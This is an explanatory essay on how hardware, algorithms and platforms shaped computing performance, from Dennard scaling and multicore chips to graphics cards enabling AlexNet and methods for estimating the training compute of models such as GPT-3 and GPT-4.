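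Sherry and Thompson compared each algorithm family's average yearly improvement with the growth of SPECint from 1978 to 2017. SPECint scores rose 50,000-fold over those 39 years, or about 32 percent a year.

| Items in the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 percent | 6 percent |
| 1 million | 30 percent | 15 percent |
| 1 billion | 43 percent | 28 percent |

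The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only when the problem has about a trillion items, but families varied widely. Nearly half hardly improved, either because the first good algorithm was already the best possible or because nobody found a better one. But 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. In most of these families, the number of steps early algorithms needed grew exponentially with problem size, so no computer could solve even a modest problem.

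These results show that both hardware and algorithms made programs faster, and that the presidential panel's claim does not hold as a general rule. The processor mattered more for a small spreadsheet or a letter in a word processor, but a new algorithm could speed up searches of a very large database as much as decades of improvements in chips.

Sherry and Thompson's comparison included only algorithms that give exact answers, although much practical software uses approximations. They also ignored fixed multipliers in the number of steps, which could have made the newer algorithms look better than they are, but the results hardly changed when they reconstructed those multipliers for 65 percent of the families. A more important limitation for this period is that some of the average gains came before processors began their fastest growth. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the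 families then known, and the rate fell in later decades.

Treating hardware and algorithms as rivals is also a little artificial, because a computer with more memory and a faster processor can take on larger problems, on which a better algorithm saves more computation.

### The web as a test case

The World Wide Web does not seem to have depended on a new level of processor speed, which suggests that speed did not decide when software moved to a new platform. Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first web browser and server in 1990 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, on a workstation with a 25 MHz processor. Intel had sold a personal computer chip with the same clock rate in 1989.

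For most home users, the telephone line was a tighter limit than the processor. A web page of 30,000 bytes is 240,000 bits, which takes about 17 seconds to arrive through a modem running at 14,400 bits a second. If the computer then needs two seconds to draw the page, the wait is 19 seconds. Doubling the processor's speed would cut that to 18 seconds, while doubling the modem's speed would cut it to about 10 and a half.

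Networks did not improve in step with processors either. Ethernet, the usual standard for connecting computers within a building, carried 10 million bits a second in 1978. According to the textbook's figures, the next standard, which was ten times as fast, did not arrive until 1995, when processors were about 250 times as fast as in 1978. Ethernet's next tenfold increase took only four years.

The web added a set of shared rules on top of the internet's existing protocols. Berners-Lee defined a way to address a page, a format for writing it, and a protocol, HTTP, that let a browser request it from a server. These rules worked on almost any make of computer. In 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the web software, so anyone could use it for free.

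The price of a connection mattered too. In late 1996 America Online, then a leading American internet service, introduced unlimited use for $19.95 a month. Under its earlier plan, customers paid $9.95 for five hours and $2.95 for each extra hour, so 30 hours a month cost $83.70. The new plan immediately cut that bill by about three quarters, faster than any improvement in chips could have.

The web also had many potential users from the start, because universities and companies already used the internet for email and file transfer, and many households had bought a computer and a modem for other reasons. New sites gave people more reason to go online, and as the number of users grew, companies had more reason to build sites.

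Bell (1997) gave processors a modest role in the shift to the web. *Beyond Moore's Law* lists the hardware, interface and network that went with each stage of computing. For the web, the hardware was "evolutionary" personal computers and workstations, along with many more servers. The new entries were the browser and the web's protocols.

Processors helped the web indirectly, by making computers cheap and useful enough for millions of people to own one. The web began on hardware that people already had, and its timing depended more on the protocols and cheaper access than on any particular gain in speed. Later, pages with video and large programs needed much faster machines.

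### Dennard scaling and the power limit

Until about 2004, manufacturers could make transistors smaller and faster without making chips much harder to cool. This was possible because of Dennard scaling, which IBM engineer Robert Dennard described in 1974.

A transistor uses power when it switches. That power is proportional to

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is the capacitance, a measure of how much electric charge the circuit must move at a given voltage, *V* is the voltage, and *f* is how often the transistor switches each second. Suppose a manufacturer divides every dimension of the chip by a factor *k*, and divides the voltage by *k* as well.

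- The capacitance falls to *C*/*k*. The charged surfaces have only 1/*k*² of their former area, but they are also *k* times closer together, which raises the capacitance by *k*.
- The smaller transistor can switch *k* times as often, so the frequency rises to *kf*.
- The power of each transistor becomes (*C*/*k*) × (*V*/*k*)² × *kf*, which equals *CV*²*f*/*k*².
- Each square millimetre now holds *k*² times as many transistors.

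The two factors of *k*² cancel, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. In a typical step from one manufacturing generation to the next, *k* is 1.4. A chip of the same size then has twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, and gives off no more heat.

If the voltage cannot fall, the power of each transistor is (*C*/*k*) × *V*² × *kf* = *CV*²*f*, the same as before. With *k*² times as many transistors in the same area, the power per square millimetre rises by a factor of *k*². It doubles with each generation and is eight times as high after three.

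A designer can avoid some of this by keeping the clock rate the same. Power per square millimetre then rises only by a factor of *k*, or 1.4, each generation. To keep it constant, the designer must slow the clock by 30 percent or leave about 30 percent of the chip switched off. After three generations of switching off more of the chip, only about 35 percent of it can work at once. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon.

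Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current even when they are off. To work at a lower voltage, a transistor also has to turn on at a lower voltage, which increases the leakage. By 2011, according to Hennessy and colleagues, designers were aiming to keep leakage to 25 percent of a chip's power, and in some fast chips it reached 50 percent. Voltages had dropped from 5 volts to just under 1 volt in 20 years, which cut the energy a transistor used each time it switched by a factor of 25 through the *V*² term alone, but little further saving was possible.

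Chips never followed Dennard's rule exactly. An Intel 80386 from the mid-1980s used about 2 watts, and a recent server processor uses 270. Manufacturers raised clock rates faster than the rule allowed, by almost 40 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, and the extra heat used up the spare cooling capacity. A chip about 2.5 centimetres on a side now produces nearly as much heat as air can remove.

Clock rates then almost stopped rising. Intel's fastest processor in the textbook's chart ran at 3.2 GHz in 2003, and the one for 2022 has the same standard rate, although it can run faster for short periods. Had the earlier growth continued, clock rates would have passed 60 GHz by 2012. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Academies, 2011) concluded that power use had made further increases "questionable from an economic perspective".

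### Sutter's warning about the free lunch

In 2004 Intel cancelled its fastest single-processor projects and turned to chips with several processors, or cores. The reason follows from the same power formula. In an example from the textbook, cutting a processor's voltage and clock rate by 15 percent each reduces its power to 0.85³, or 61 percent, of the original. Two such cores together use 23 percent more power than the original processor and can do up to 70 percent more work.

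Two cores do more work than one only if the software gives both something to do. Herb Sutter, a software designer at Microsoft who chaired the standards committee for the C++ language, warned programmers that this would change their jobs (Sutter, 2005). He said they had enjoyed a "free lunch" because faster computers made their programs faster without any effort on their part. With several cores, they would have to divide a program into parts that could run at the same time. That March, Dr. Dobb's brought the same warning to a wider audience in *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software*.

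Dividing a program helps less than the number of cores suggests. Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframes at IBM, had explained why in 1967. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *n* cores share the rest, then

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

A program runs faster on several cores only if programmers divide its work among them. If a tenth of the work must be done sequentially, four cores make the program 3.1 times as fast as one core would, and 16 cores make it 6.4 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

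Sutter was right that unchanged programs would gain less speed from new processors, but they still gained some. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* finds an improvement of 21 percent a year, which made an unchanged program more than four times as fast after eight years. At the old rate of 52 percent, it would have run 28 times as fast. The slowdown was a problem for software companies that had counted on the old rate, but most of their customers were already satisfied with the speed of their word processors.

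### Phones and data centres

In a talk, Hennessy (2020) described three changes that came together: the end of Dennard scaling, the difficulty of getting more from parallel processing, and a shift in how people used computers. Software was moving from the desktop to mobile devices and to cloud computing, in which people use computers in distant data centres over a network. Both helped cope with limited power, although neither began only for that reason.

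The battery limits how much power a phone's processor can use. A desktop processor that uses 65 watts would empty a 5 watt-hour battery in less than five minutes, while a processor that uses 1 watt would run for five hours. A phone also has no fan, so it can't get rid of much heat. Most phone makers chose processors with designs from the British company ARM, whose simpler instructions took less power and less silicon than Intel's. Later phones combined fast cores with slower, more efficient ones. The iPhone 14 Pro has two fast cores and four efficient ones.

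Efficiency is measured by the energy used per task, not by power. In another of the textbook's examples, one processor uses 20 percent more power than its rival but finishes the same task in 70 percent of the time, so it uses 84 percent of the energy (1.2 × 0.7). A phone can save energy by finishing a task quickly and then switching most of itself off.

*Moore's Law evolved the PC industry; Bell's Law disrupted it* (Bell, 2014) describes media players, smartphones and tablets as new computer classes. Bell says that hardware, networks and interfaces together made these smaller, more specialized devices possible. Established companies could keep up with Moore's law by selling faster personal computers, but the new classes disrupted their business. He also says cloud computing, which he dates to about 2006, was essential because it gave small devices access to storage and processing over mobile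 networks and Wi-Fi.

Bell's earlier forecasts show how hard the timing was to predict. In 1997 he correctly expected more pocket computers costing $100 to $500, but he also thought cheap devices combining a television and a telephone would soon become a common way to reach the web. Smartphones filled that role instead, and Apple did not announce the iPhone until 2007.

Software developers moved to phones even though phones had slower processors than personal computers. They had moved to early minicomputers and microcomputers despite the same drawback. People carried phones everywhere, and phones had cameras and a constant network connection, which let software do things it could not do on a faster desktop computer. By 2021 companies were selling about 1.8 billion mobile phones a year, compared with 357 million personal computers.

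Data centres get around the limits of a single processor by using very large numbers of ordinary servers. The largest contain tens of thousands of machines that work together as one computer. They suit services such as web search because each user's request is a separate job. A million simultaneous searches can keep thousands of servers busy, and Amdahl's law is much less of an obstacle because the requests don't have to wait for one another. Adding a server lets the service handle more people but does not make each search much faster.

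With so many servers, some are always broken. If each of 50,000 servers fails once every three years on average, about 46 fail every day. Operators buy inexpensive machines and write software that moves work away from the ones that fail, instead of paying for hardware that almost never fails. They also watch costs closely. Hennessy and colleagues put the yearly cost of the computers and network equipment in one such centre at about $50 million, so a 10 percent improvement in price-performance saves about $5 million a year.

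The two responses depend on each other. When a user points a phone's camera at a foreign-language sign, Google Translate can send the picture to a data centre, which recognizes the text and returns a translation. The phone needs only enough computing power to take the picture and display the result. The National Academies' 2011 report also described smartphones as devices that use computers elsewhere on the network when they need to.

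The hardware claim has more support for phones than for the web, because a phone that fits in a pocket and runs for a day needed chips that could do a lot of work with little energy. The useful improvement was lower energy use per task, so developers who looked only at the speed of the fastest processor would have missed the new platform.

### Specialized chips

Phones and data centres still relied mainly on general-purpose processors. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) argues that computing is now splitting into a "fast lane" of applications that get powerful chips designed for them and a "slow lane" of applications that have to use general-purpose processors, which improve less and less.

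Suppose a company designs a chip that does one task ten times as fast as the best general-purpose processor, and never improves it. When general-purpose processors improved 52 percent a year, they would have caught up in five and a half years. At 23 percent a year they would take 11 years, and at 9 percent nearly 27. So in 1995 it often made sense to wait for the next Intel processor rather than design a specialized chip, but by 2015 such a chip could keep its advantage for longer than its owner was likely to use it.

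Specialized chips are faster partly because they waste less energy. Hennessy and colleagues report that, in a recent manufacturing process, adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes about 50 times as much energy as adding two 8-bit whole numbers, and fetching a 32-bit number from main memory takes nearly 200,000 times as much. If a task needs only short numbers and the chip can keep them close to where it uses them, the same energy can power 10 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic circuits.

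Specialized chips suit only some applications, partly because they are expensive to develop. The masks alone, which are the patterns a factory uses to print a chip's circuits, cost about $20 million for one advanced process. That adds $20 to the cost of each chip if a million are made, but $2,000 if only 10,000 are made. A specialized chip therefore needs either a very large market or a buyer with a great deal of computing to do. The application also has to repeat the same kind of calculation many times, which a word processor or payroll program does not.

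The higher growth rate in the latest edition of the textbook slightly weakens Thompson and Spanuth's conclusion. At that rate, programs that stay on general-purpose processors double in speed about every eight years, instead of every 20. But computers typically last three to seven years, so at either rate the owner of a specialized chip has little reason to return to a general-purpose one. Computer games had by then given graphics chips a market large enough to pay for their development, and neural networks would soon run on the same chips.

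## 2009 to 2017: neural networks move to graphics chips

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer sets by working through examples. The usual training method, backpropagation, was well known by the late 1980s. In 1989 researchers combined it with convolutional networks, the kind that later became standard for recognizing pictures. Most computer vision researchers then ignored the combination for two decades. In 2012 a convolutional network won the field's main contest by a wide margin, and a year later the vast majority of entrants used one.

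The mathematics changed less in those years than the hardware did, so many accounts of the breakthrough begin with the graphics chip, or GPU.

### Training as matrix multiplication

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of the dots in a picture, and produces another list. To get one output, the computer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. A computer normally handles a batch of examples together, so the whole layer becomes

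*Y* = *f*(*W* × *X*)

where each column of the table *X* holds one example, each row of *W* holds the weights for one output, and *f* is the simple function. Multiplying tables of numbers in this way is matrix multiplication.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The computer runs a batch of examples forward through the layers to get predictions.
2. It compares the predictions with the right answers and calculates an error.
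3. It works backward through the layers to find how the error would change if each weight changed.
4. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Almost all the arithmetic is in the forward and backward steps. The backward step needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward step, because the computer has to find how the error depends on both the layer's weights and its inputs. AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, had a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and trained on 128 pictures at a time. The forward step for that layer takes 4,096 × 4,096 × 128 multiplications and about as many additions, or 4.3 billion FLOP. With the backward step, the total is about 13 billion.

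The work is easy to divide because none of the layer's 524,288 outputs per batch depends on another. The calculation also has almost no branches, so the circuits that ordinary processors use to predict branches are of little use. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture, divide just as well.

Games need similar arithmetic to move shapes and colour pixels on a screen, and chip makers had designed graphics chips to do it in parallel. A graphics chip has many simple cores and spends more of its transistors on arithmetic than on caches and control. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains why using many slower cores saves power. If a core's power use rises with the square of its clock rate, the power for one fast core can run 16 cores at a quarter of the speed, which together do four times as much work. Intel made the same trade-off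 to a lesser degree when it turned to multiple cores after Dennard scaling ended.

In the 1980s and 1990s, several groups built special hardware for neural networks, but this hardware had no market like the one for games to cover the cost of each new design. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field, credits the large, competitive video game market with driving down the price of graphics cards.

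### The speed-up that Raina, Madhavan and Ng measured

Existing programs ran faster on a new Intel processor without changes, but they had to be rewritten to benefit from a graphics chip. A few researchers had tried this with small neural networks from about 2004. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) showed how much the chips could speed up larger networks.

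The three Stanford researchers trained deep belief networks, an early type of many-layered network, on small, unlabeled patches of photographs. They compared an Nvidia GTX 280, a consumer graphics card with 240 cores, with a 3.16 GHz dual-core processor. The times below are for one million examples.

| Weights in the network | Dual-core processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 times |
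| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 times |

Training the largest network on ten million examples would therefore have taken two weeks on the processor and about five hours on the graphics card. Published networks of the same type had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights. With the card, Raina and colleagues could train one with about 100 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks.

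The well-known figure of 70 times overstates the graphics card's advantage. Between the second and third rows, the number of weights grew about 9-fold and the card's time grew 7.5-fold, about as expected, but the processor's time grew 31-fold. Most of the jump in the speed-up therefore came from the processor's poor performance on large networks, and 13 to 16 times better reflects the difference when both worked well. The distinction hardly mattered to someone who wanted to train a large network in 2009, since the processor's poor performance was the obstacle.

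Later accounts have also confused the speed-up figures. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) cites an initial speed-up of 5 to 15 times, rising to more than 35 by 2012. But Raina and colleagues measured the speed-up of 5 to 15 times on sparse coding, a different method that describes each picture as a combination of a few building blocks. Their evidence suggests that the initial speed-up for neural networks was higher.

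Amdahl's law still limited the speedup. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the card, most of the time went to moving numbers there from the computer's main memory. They reduced these transfers by keeping all the weights on the card throughout training and sending the examples over in large batches. This worked only for networks that fit in the card's memory, which was 1 GB in 2009.

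### AlexNet

The contest that made graphics chips standard used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained a program on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and the organizers tested it on pictures it had not seen. The program had up to five guesses at each picture's category, and the organizers counted an error if all of them were wrong.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes the winning entry, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto. It had an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Their team was the only one that year to use a neural network.

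AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights. It was too big for one graphics card, so the team split it across two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer cards with 3 GB of memory each, and trained it for five to six days. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, estimates the training compute by assuming that the cards sustained a third of their peak speed:

2 cards × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

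Counting the operations in the network instead gives 4.7 × 10^17, so the two methods agree well. The winning entry needed several times as much computation because it averaged the predictions of seven networks. A single network had an error rate of about 18 percent, which would still have won easily.

Each card could do about eight times as many calculations per second as a quad-core processor of the time and read its memory nearly ten times as fast, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*. At the same efficiency, one such processor would have needed about three months to train a single network. Designing a network takes many attempts, and a team that waited that long for each result could try only four ideas a year.

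The team also sped up training by replacing negative totals with zero, instead of using the smoother functions that were common before. This let a small test network reach the same error in a sixth of the training steps, a gain nearly as large as the one from the graphics card. A new technique called dropout randomly switched off half the outputs in some layers during training, so the network could not rely on any particular combination of them. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps needed, but without it the network memorized its examples.

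Krizhevsky and colleagues thought hardware was the main limit. They wrote that the size of their network depended mostly on their graphics cards' memory and how long they were willing to train it, and that they expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". They publicly released their program for graphics chips, and other researchers used it for years.

### The case for data

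A rival explanation is based on the second half of that prediction. ImageNet appeared only in 2009. Most earlier collections of labelled pictures had tens of thousands of images, few enough for a large network to memorize.

Choosing one category out of 1,000 provides about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million training labels provided about 12 million bits. A collection of 10,000 pictures would have provided less than a hundredth as much. But 12 million bits was still too little to set the network's 60 million weights, so the team enlarged the collection by cropping each picture in slightly different ways and adding mirror images. They reported that they would otherwise have had to use a much smaller network.

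ImageNet's makers gathered its pictures from the web and paid people to label them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Nobody could have done this in 1989, even with much faster computers, so the breakthrough also depended on an earlier platform shift, the move to the web.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) disagrees that the breakthrough required large datasets. It counts only two of the steps that led to the breakthrough as necessary: far more computation, and some function between layers that keeps training stable. That may be true of neural networks in general, but it is hard to reconcile with AlexNet, which had trouble with memorizing its training data even on the largest collection available.

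Still, the data alone was not enough. The first contest, in 2010, already had about 1.2 million training pictures, but the winners that year and the next used features designed by hand and had error rates above 25 percent. When Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a neural network on the 2010 pictures, its error rate was 17.0 percent. The pictures were the same, so the improvement came from the method and the computing power to run it.

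### Two more decades of Moore's law

Jeff Dean, who led much of Google's early work on large neural networks, attributes the delay to a lack of computing power. Dean recalls that researchers were excited in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when they saw that networks could learn from raw data, but computers of the time could handle only "almost toy-sized problems". Some researchers, including Dean, tried to get more computation by dividing the work among several processors, but most of the field moved on to other methods. In Dean's view, networks became practical after two more decades of improvement driven by Moore's law, and graphics cards then provided the final increase.

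LeNet, a small convolutional network that grew out of the 1989 work, needs about 417,000 multiplications per picture, and AlexNet needs more than 2,000 times as many. The growth rates in the textbook by Hennessy and colleagues imply that a single processor also became about 2,000 times faster from 1989 to 2012. A 2012 processor could therefore have run AlexNet on a picture in about the time a 1989 processor would have taken to run LeNet.

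But AlexNet also had to train on a million pictures many times over, and general-purpose processors were not fast enough for that, while the two graphics cards were. Dean's account therefore explains why nothing like AlexNet could have appeared in 1995, but not why AlexNet appeared in 2012 instead of several years later.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on programs that learn by trial and error, makes a broader claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He attributes this to Moore's law, or more generally to the steady fall in the cost of computation. Researchers plan as if the amount of computation were fixed, in which case adding expert knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But the amount grows enormously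 over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

Suppose expert knowledge makes a program as good as a general one that uses eight times the computation. If the cost of computation halves every two years, the general program matches it after six years on the same budget and then surpasses it. The expert program improves further only if the experts think of something new.

Sutton gives four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning succeeded at Go. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later did better still. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed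 features.

These examples are all successes picked in hindsight. Sutton does not count the general methods that used a great deal of computation and failed, so the essay cannot show how often the rule holds. AlexNet is also an imperfect example, because it relied partly on built-in knowledge. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that no collection of pictures could fully specify the task, so a network needed such knowledge to make up for the missing data. They chose a convolutional network because it assumes that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Sutton allows for such assumptions in modern networks, so his lesson amounts to building in only a little knowledge and leaving the rest to learning.

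### The hardware lottery

Falling computing costs help every method that can use more computation, but some more than others. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that this unequal benefit is how hardware determines which methods succeed. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, "not because the idea is superior to alternative research directions".

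Hooker calls the years before 2012 the lost decades of neural networks. An ordinary processor fetches data from memory through a single channel, which suits a long series of varied instructions but suits matrix multiplication poorly. The few parallel computers companies built in the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, mostly served a different kind of AI, in which programmers wrote down facts and logical rules. LISP and Prolog, the usual programming languages of AI research, also suited this rule-based approach. Progress on neural networks had to wait for the graphics chip, which was made for video games and, by what Hooker describes as a fluke, was also good at the arithmetic the networks needed. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, likewise calls the graphics chip one of history's "happiest accidents" in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026).

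Graphics chips did not come to suit neural networks entirely by accident. Neural networks rely on matrix multiplication, which is also common in science and engineering. By the mid-2000s, graphics chip makers were looking for uses beyond games and were already adapting and advertising their products for general calculation, though they did not have neural networks in mind.

Without graphics chips, neural networks would probably still have succeeded, but later, at greater cost, and first inside a few large companies. Single processors improved by 23 percent a year from 2003 to 2011, and at that rate an eightfold gain takes ten years. A small university team might therefore have had to wait until the early 2020s to do what the Toronto team did in 2012. A rich company would not have had to wait. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. According to Hooker,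 another team did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

This estimate covers only neural networks. Hooker makes the larger argument that some other method might have won on different hardware, but the evidence for that is thin. Hooker's main recent example is the capsule network, which is designed to recognize objects from unfamiliar angles. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips, so few people can test it at scale. Nobody knows whether it would have done better than convolutional networks with suitable hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to say which ideas would have succeeded on other machines.

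The argument became stronger once companies started designing chips specifically for neural networks. According to Dean, Google calculated that running its new speech recognition network on ordinary processors could mean doubling the number of computers in its data centres. Google instead designed the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip that does little besides matrix multiplication on low-precision numbers. It ran trained networks on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and graphics chips of its day. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so makers design for methods that already have paying users. A method that needs different arithmetic then falls further behind with each generation of chips.

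### Unused capacity and the growth of training runs

Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months in the years after. Chips improved much more slowly than the later rate. Graphics chips alone would have given neural networks one large jump in compute, followed by growth at the pace of new chips.

Epoch AI has suggested that for several years developers had more hardware available than they were using, which it calls a "compute overhang". Experiments in 2010 were small compared with what researchers could have run. Once AlexNet and its successors showed that larger networks gave better results, developers could scale up by using more of the chips already on sale. The spare capacity ran out at around 10^22 FLOP, about 20,000 times AlexNet's training compute. Growth in training compute then slowed in about 2018 because it required large dedicated clusters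 of chips and better hardware.

The training runs themselves give this some support. OpenAI worked out the chips and time behind three well-known image recognition networks.

| Network | Graphics cards | Days | Peak speed per card | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 | 5 to 6 | 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.006 petaflop/s-days |
| VGG (2014) | 4 | 15 | 5.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.1 petaflop/s-days |
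| Xception (2016) | 60 | 30 | 8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 5 petaflop/s-days |

From AlexNet to Xception, training compute grew nearly 900-fold. Faster graphics cards account for a factor of about 5. The remaining factor of more than 160 came from using 30 times as many cards for more than five times as long. OpenAI likewise attributes the wider growth in training compute mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

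Companies had room to use more hardware for training. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. It also believed that most neural network computation went into running finished models, so companies could switch some of the chips used for that work to training.

The supposed limit of 10^22 FLOP is also plausible. With cards that peak at 10^13 FLOP/s and sustain a third of that, a training run of this size takes about 1,200 cards for a month. A company could buy 60 cards without much planning, but 1,200 cards training one neural network need a building with enough power and cooling, and fast connections between them.

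None of this measures how much capacity was idle. Epoch AI proposed the explanation to account for the slowdown, so the slowdown is not independent evidence for it. The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, and its size depends on whether one counts two exceptionally large Go-playing programs from DeepMind. Epoch AI itself writes that it is "not confident in this explanation".

OpenAI's history of the period also suggests another reason why some chips went unused, which is that nobody yet knew how to use them to train a single network. The usual way to train on many chips is to give each one a different part of a batch of training examples and then combine the results. Beyond a certain batch size, extra examples add little to each step, and from 2014 to 2016 this made larger training runs less worthwhile. In 2016 and 2017 researchers found ways to train with much larger batches, and chip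 makers sold faster connections between chips.

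## Measuring the growth of training compute, 2018 to 2024

In 2012 the AlexNet team trained its network on two graphics cards for less than a week. In 2016 an experiment called Neural Architecture Search used 800 cards for four weeks. To calculate a growth rate from runs like these, researchers have to estimate the FLOP in each one, because developers seldom publish it.

Estimates of the yearly growth in training compute range from a factor of about 3 to more than 11. Most of this range comes from differences in which models researchers count and over which years. Researchers largely agree on how to estimate the compute used to train a single model.

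### Estimating the compute of one model

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can count the arithmetic. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the forward step takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and the backward step another 4, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer goes through the same text more than once, each pass counts again.

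OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is a convenient example because OpenAI disclosed both numbers. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, give 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so the training compute was

6 × 1.746 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. That is more than 600,000 times the estimate for AlexNet.

The shortcut assumes that the computer uses every parameter once per token, which is not true of all networks. AlexNet's convolutional layers reuse their weights many times for each picture, so multiplying its 60 million weights by 6 and by the number of training examples gives a result about 12 times too low. The shortcut gives too high a result for some newer language models, which consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to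 its database, therefore counts only the active experts.

A second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips sustain in practice. They lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or other chips. Google's paper *LaMDA* (2022) gives all four numbers for a language model: 1,024 chips, 57.7 days, a peak of 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and a utilisation of 56.5 percent. Their product is 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than for GPT-3.

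Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent, which would have given 1.9 to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for LaMDA, a little too low. The same range would have been too high for GPT-3, since Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites a utilisation of 25 percent. Epoch AI prefers to count the arithmetic operations when it can.

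The two methods usually agree closely enough to estimate a growth rate. When OpenAI applied both to Neural Architecture Search, it got 22 petaflop/s-days from counting operations and 31 from hardware use. The gap was smaller for most other systems it checked.

Neither method works well when a company discloses almost nothing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) starts instead from the $100 million that OpenAI said it had spent. At the rental prices of the time, that would have bought 24 to 69 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. Assuming 1.63 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, Lohn got 1.4 to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

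Epoch AI also estimates undisclosed training compute from test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to another model's score. This method assumes that the model uses compute about as efficiently as those used to fit the curve. Using the estimates to show that more compute improves scores would be circular, so Epoch AI labels them and recommends leaving them out of such studies.

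Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value nine times in ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative. If that margin is taken literally, GPT-4's compute could be anywhere from about 2 to 2,000 times GPT-3's. Lohn's calculation suggests that the uncertainty is smaller, although it relies on OpenAI's round number and assumed prices.

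Errors like these affect growth estimates less over longer periods. If the last estimate in a series covering *T* years is wrong by a factor of *e*, the yearly growth factor calculated from the first and last values is wrong by a factor of *e*^(1/*T*). A threefold error changes the yearly growth factor by 44 percent over 3 years but by only 8 percent over 14. Fitting a line to many models reduces the effect further, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

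### OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the growth of training compute widely known with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which includes the AlexNet estimate. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Their data ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself.

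Training compute grew by a factor of 300,000, or 18.2 doublings, between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. That is 61 months, so each doubling took about 3.4 months. OpenAI first compared this growth with a version of Moore's law with an 18-month doubling time, under which compute would have grown 12-fold. AI Impacts, a research group, quoted that original wording at the time. OpenAI later changed the comparison to a two-year doubling time, which gives a factor of 7.

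The arithmetic is correct, but the rate depends heavily on where the series ends. Xception, an image recognition network in OpenAI's analysis, came four years after AlexNet and took nearly 900 times as much compute to train. If the series ended with Xception, the doubling time would be about 5 months.

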